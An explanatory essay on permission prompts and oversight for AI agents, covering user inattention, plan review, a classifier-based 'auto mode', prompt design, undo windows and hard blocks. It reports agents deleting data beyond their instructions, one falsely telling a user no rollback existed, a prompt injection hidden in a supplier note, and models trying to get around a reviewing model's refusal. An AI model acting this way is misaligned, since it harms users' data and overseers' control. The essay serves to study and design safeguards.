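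Many people stop reading permission prompts. In a small survey in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 users of AI agents said they read the prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review contributed to 105 of these, and 80 involved automatic approval, which some users had switched on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

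A high approval rate doesn't by itself show inattention. If 97% of the commands are fine, a perfectly careful user will approve 97% of them, and so will a careless user who refuses 3% at random. To tell the two apart, researchers have to plant a bad request and see whether the user catches it.

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so the rule's *m* fell from about 0.17 to about 0.05.

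This is the most direct evidence that more prompts make people less careful, but the exact figures may not apply to ordinary users. The testers worked in a study environment, so they had less to lose than someone looking after their own database. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who had got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic also published the result to support its automatic alternative. But even if real users were three times as attentive as these testers, they would still miss most dangerous commands.

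Showing people fewer prompts doesn't necessarily make them more attentive. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to approve all 18 blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions. In a second group, a model handled eight harmless actions and people reviewed the other ten, blocking 53.9% of the unrequested actions. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so this doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, but it suggests that people let many unrequested actions through even when they aren't tired.

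Some of those approvals may have been real choices. When asked about every action, 88% of people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which is harmless and possibly useful. But 35% also let it permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had told it to delete.

A third group in Yan's study wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for actions such as spending money or deleting something. This group's blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who were asked to approve each action, although rules set in advance might be expected to protect people from clicking "approve" when tired. The group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. A "never" rule worked whenever somebody chose one. Perhaps writing the rules made people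 feel that they had already made the important decisions. Yan also recruited some of this group later than the others, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

### Why plans get more scrutiny than commands

Users seem to pay more attention when an agent presents a plan. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Attention can't explain the whole gap, because users may reject a reasonable plan if they prefer another approach, whereas most single commands offer little to disagree with.

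The best independent evidence comes from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of real coding sessions that open-source developers agreed to share. First released in April 2026, it had grown to almost 18,000 sessions by September, mostly with Claude Code. When Claude Code finishes planning and is ready to change code, it calls a tool that presents the plan to the user. This tool accounts for 0.1% of all tool calls, but it was the last call in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted. Evidently, users often stop the agent at this point, before it has changed anything.

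The paper gives no approval rate for plans, but its totals allow a rough estimate. Users interrupted about 4.5% of turns, which would be about 10,000 interruptions across all 229,000 prompts. About 1,500 of those came right after a plan. Agents presented 2,966 plans, so users interrupted roughly half of them. Counting only the Claude Code sessions, the share is closer to a third, and it could be lower still because some interruptions come before the agent has used any tool. These estimates are broadly similar to Anthropic's 39%.

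Users also correct the agent after it finishes some work. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted the agent or objected to its work on 50.2% of prompts, while Claude Code stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns. An AI model labelled the objections and made some mistakes, but people who object this often are checking at least some of the agent's work. They may skim permission prompts because raw commands are hard to review, and save their attention for results they can judge.

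Instead of dozens of command prompts, the user sees one plan that describes a goal in ordinary language, and rejecting it wastes little work. But a plan covers only what the agent expects to do. A sensible plan for the PocketOS task would not have included deleting a volume, because deletion came up only after the agent encountered the wrong credentials. So a developer who approves a plan still needs protection against steps that aren't in it.

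### Letting a second model review the commands

Anthropic responded to inattentive users by handing most of the reviewing to another model. In August 2026, it made this "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. Anthropic describes three levels of checking. Tools that only read information run freely, and so do edits to files inside the project, because the user can reverse them with version control. The reviewing model, a classifier, decides whether any other potentially damaging action may go ahead.

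The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking. If the result is to block, it checks again with written reasoning. The agent receives the reason for a block and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software asks the user what to do.

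In Anthropic's first published tests, the quick judgement alone would have blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. Adding the second look cut this to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The dangerous actions were only 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, so the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

Auto mode still did much better than the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment. It blocked 89% of the commands, while they blocked 13.6%, and its rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This second comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

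Auto mode did much worse in an outside test. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that it missed 81% of the risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Many of these actions were changes to files, which the classifier never checks. The test probably used an early version, and its scenarios were much harder than the clearly dangerous commands that Anthropic planted. But agents often act too early when an instruction is ambiguous, so this test may be closer to the cases that matter here. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* also warns that the classifier may let a risky action through if the user's intent is unclear.

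A model that reviews commands is therefore a good replacement for a user who has stopped reading permission prompts, but a poor one for a user who knows what they want and checks carefully. Anthropic takes much the same view and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Four ways to protect the caller's old fare

The airline could protect the caller against an unwanted cancellation in four ways, shown in the table.

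| Design | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | The agent says, "I'll sort out the old booking, OK?" | "Yes" may only mean that she is listening |
| Named action and effect | The agent says, "Shall I cancel your Friday flight? You can't get that fare back." | It needs her attention and a correct description |
| Delay | The airline waits an hour before it cancels, and texts her a link to stop it | She has to see the message in time |
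| Outside block | The booking system refuses the cancellation until she confirms it in the airline's app | It slows down callers who do want to cancel |

Hossain and colleagues compare the first two most directly. Their examples concern an agent that handles emails, documents and purchases. In one, the user wants to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and it then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt that shows only this last step gives the user no reason to refuse.

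The researchers assigned 80 volunteers to four kinds of prompt, 20 to each. Everyone judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
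| The same facts, arranged around the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly helped. Stating the effect seems to have reduced unsafe approvals a little further and saved time compared with the log, but with so few people the further reduction could be due to chance. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points in favour of stating the effect, with an interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

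These volunteers did far better than Anthropic's testers, probably because they judged only 12 requests and half were unsafe. A customer who sees one unsafe request in a thousand won't be as alert. The ranking of the four prompts is therefore more useful than the percentages.

The better prompt takes about twice as long as the short one, but the extra time is worthwhile for a costly action. At 50 cents per 16 seconds, that time costs about 52 cents. The better prompt raised the share of mistakes caught from 45% to 76%, which would save an average of about $3,000 per unwanted action if each one cost $10,000. It would then pay for itself if more than about one in 6,000 of the actions it checks were unwanted. If the improvement in everyday use were only a tenth as large, the threshold would be about one in 600.

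*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed existing designs and found that most approval prompts show a single raw command, while some contain only "Allow this action?" and leave users to guess what the action is. Users may not be able to tell what even a short command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but permits any code the script contains.

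The description also has to come from a reliable source. Hossain and colleagues build theirs from a record of what the agent's tools did, not from the agent's own account, which would pass any misunderstanding on to the user. The PocketOS agent apparently mistook the data it was deleting for test data, so a prompt in its own words would probably have repeated the mistake.

### How little a "yes" can mean

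If the agent only asks "OK?", the caller's "yes" is as ambiguous as her "Okay, thanks" was, because she may be agreeing to the new flight and not the cancellation. The studies of doctors suggest that a question's wording can make one answer easier to give than another, and "OK?" is easiest to answer with "yes".

Hossain and colleagues' figures give a rough measure of how strongly a "yes" indicates that a person wants an action. With the short description, people approved 91.7% of harmless requests and 55.0% of unsafe ones, so a "yes" was about 1.7 times as likely for a harmless request. If there is a 10% chance that the caller doesn't want the cancellation, a "yes" to this kind of prompt lowers it to about 6%. When the prompt states the effect, the ratio rises to about 3.5, and the chance falls to 3%. With people as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, who approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands,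 the chance would fall only to about 9%, even if they approved everything they wanted.

Software can also misjudge what a user's approval covers. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. One user had told the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and both the agent and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. In other cases, the user had approved something similar earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

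The airline's agent can reduce the ambiguity by asking a question that "yes" doesn't answer, such as "Do you want to keep the Friday booking or cancel it?" A caller who wasn't listening will probably say "Sorry, what?", and the agent can explain again. If she says "cancel it", she has at least named the action herself. None of these studies tested this kind of question, but it takes no more time than "OK?" and gives the agent a much clearer answer. The agent should still tell her that if she cancels, she will lose the fare for good, because she may not know that when she chooses.

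### Delays and undo

A delay postpones an action so that someone can cancel it, and an undo reverses an action that has taken effect. Both help with mistakes that the caller couldn't have caught when the agent asked. She might hang up, look at her calendar and realise that she still needs the old flight. Railway's 48-hour window for deleted volumes works similarly.

Neither helps if the user doesn't know about it. Suppose the airline can restore the booking in full for an hour, but only 60% of callers who need this read the text message in time. The window then recovers 60% of the loss on average. In the earlier example, this would reduce the expected loss from an unwanted action from $10,000 to $4,000, and the agent should still ask an attentive user unless it is more than about 99.99% sure that the user wants the action. The Replit user nearly lost his data because the agent told him that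 a rollback didn't exist when it did.

A delay also has a downside when the caller does want the action. If the airline refunds part of the fare only for cancellations made before noon, she could miss the refund by waiting an hour. For an email, a short delay before sending works much better than an undo afterwards, because the recipient may already have read it.

The experiments by Hossain and colleagues and by Yan didn't test delays, so there are no comparable figures. But taking reversibility into account can improve the prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, proposes that prompts show whether the user can recover from an action, with stronger warnings or a second confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse. An agent that asks only about actions it can't easily undo also asks fewer questions, so the user may still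 be paying attention when it asks about the old fare.

Claude Code follows this logic when it allows edits inside a project without a permission prompt, and the outside test shows where that can go wrong. If a live system reads a changed file before the edit is undone, version control restores the text but doesn't reverse what happened as a result. A developer who relies on undo has to check that it reverses those effects too.

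### Blocks that the agent cannot waive

An outside block stops an action even if the agent judges it acceptable or the user quickly clicks "yes". Claude Code now has some of these blocks. Its classifier is supposed never to approve sending a company's code or passwords to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This extra step is a stronger sign of intent than clicking "yes", but the block still depends on the classifier recognising the action.

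Hossain and colleagues also tested using their record of the agent's actions to block any action that appeared to break the user's instructions or for which the system lacked evidence. For one agent, this reduced the share of runs in which an unsafe action went through from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work. That is a larger improvement than any of their prompts achieved, though the two tests weren't directly comparable. The monitor behind the block detected only 89.2% of violations.

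Simple limits on an agent's access can help even when nobody has foreseen the exact mistake. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 deleted files in a handful of cases where users had given it full access to their computers without a sandbox, an isolated area that restricts what a program can reach. The model tried to change a setting for temporary files but wiped the user's whole home directory instead. A confirmation prompt might not have helped, since the deletion was unintended and the command may have looked routine. A sandbox without access to the rest of the home directory would have prevented the loss.

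But agents often look for another route when something blocks them. OpenAI tested this by starting tasks just after a reviewing model had refused an action. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never did. When the obstacle was an ordinary warning or an "access denied" message, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, but they show why a block should prevent an effect, not just one command that causes it. If the airline's system blocks cancellations but lets the agent change the passenger's name or move the flight to another date, the caller could still lose her fare.
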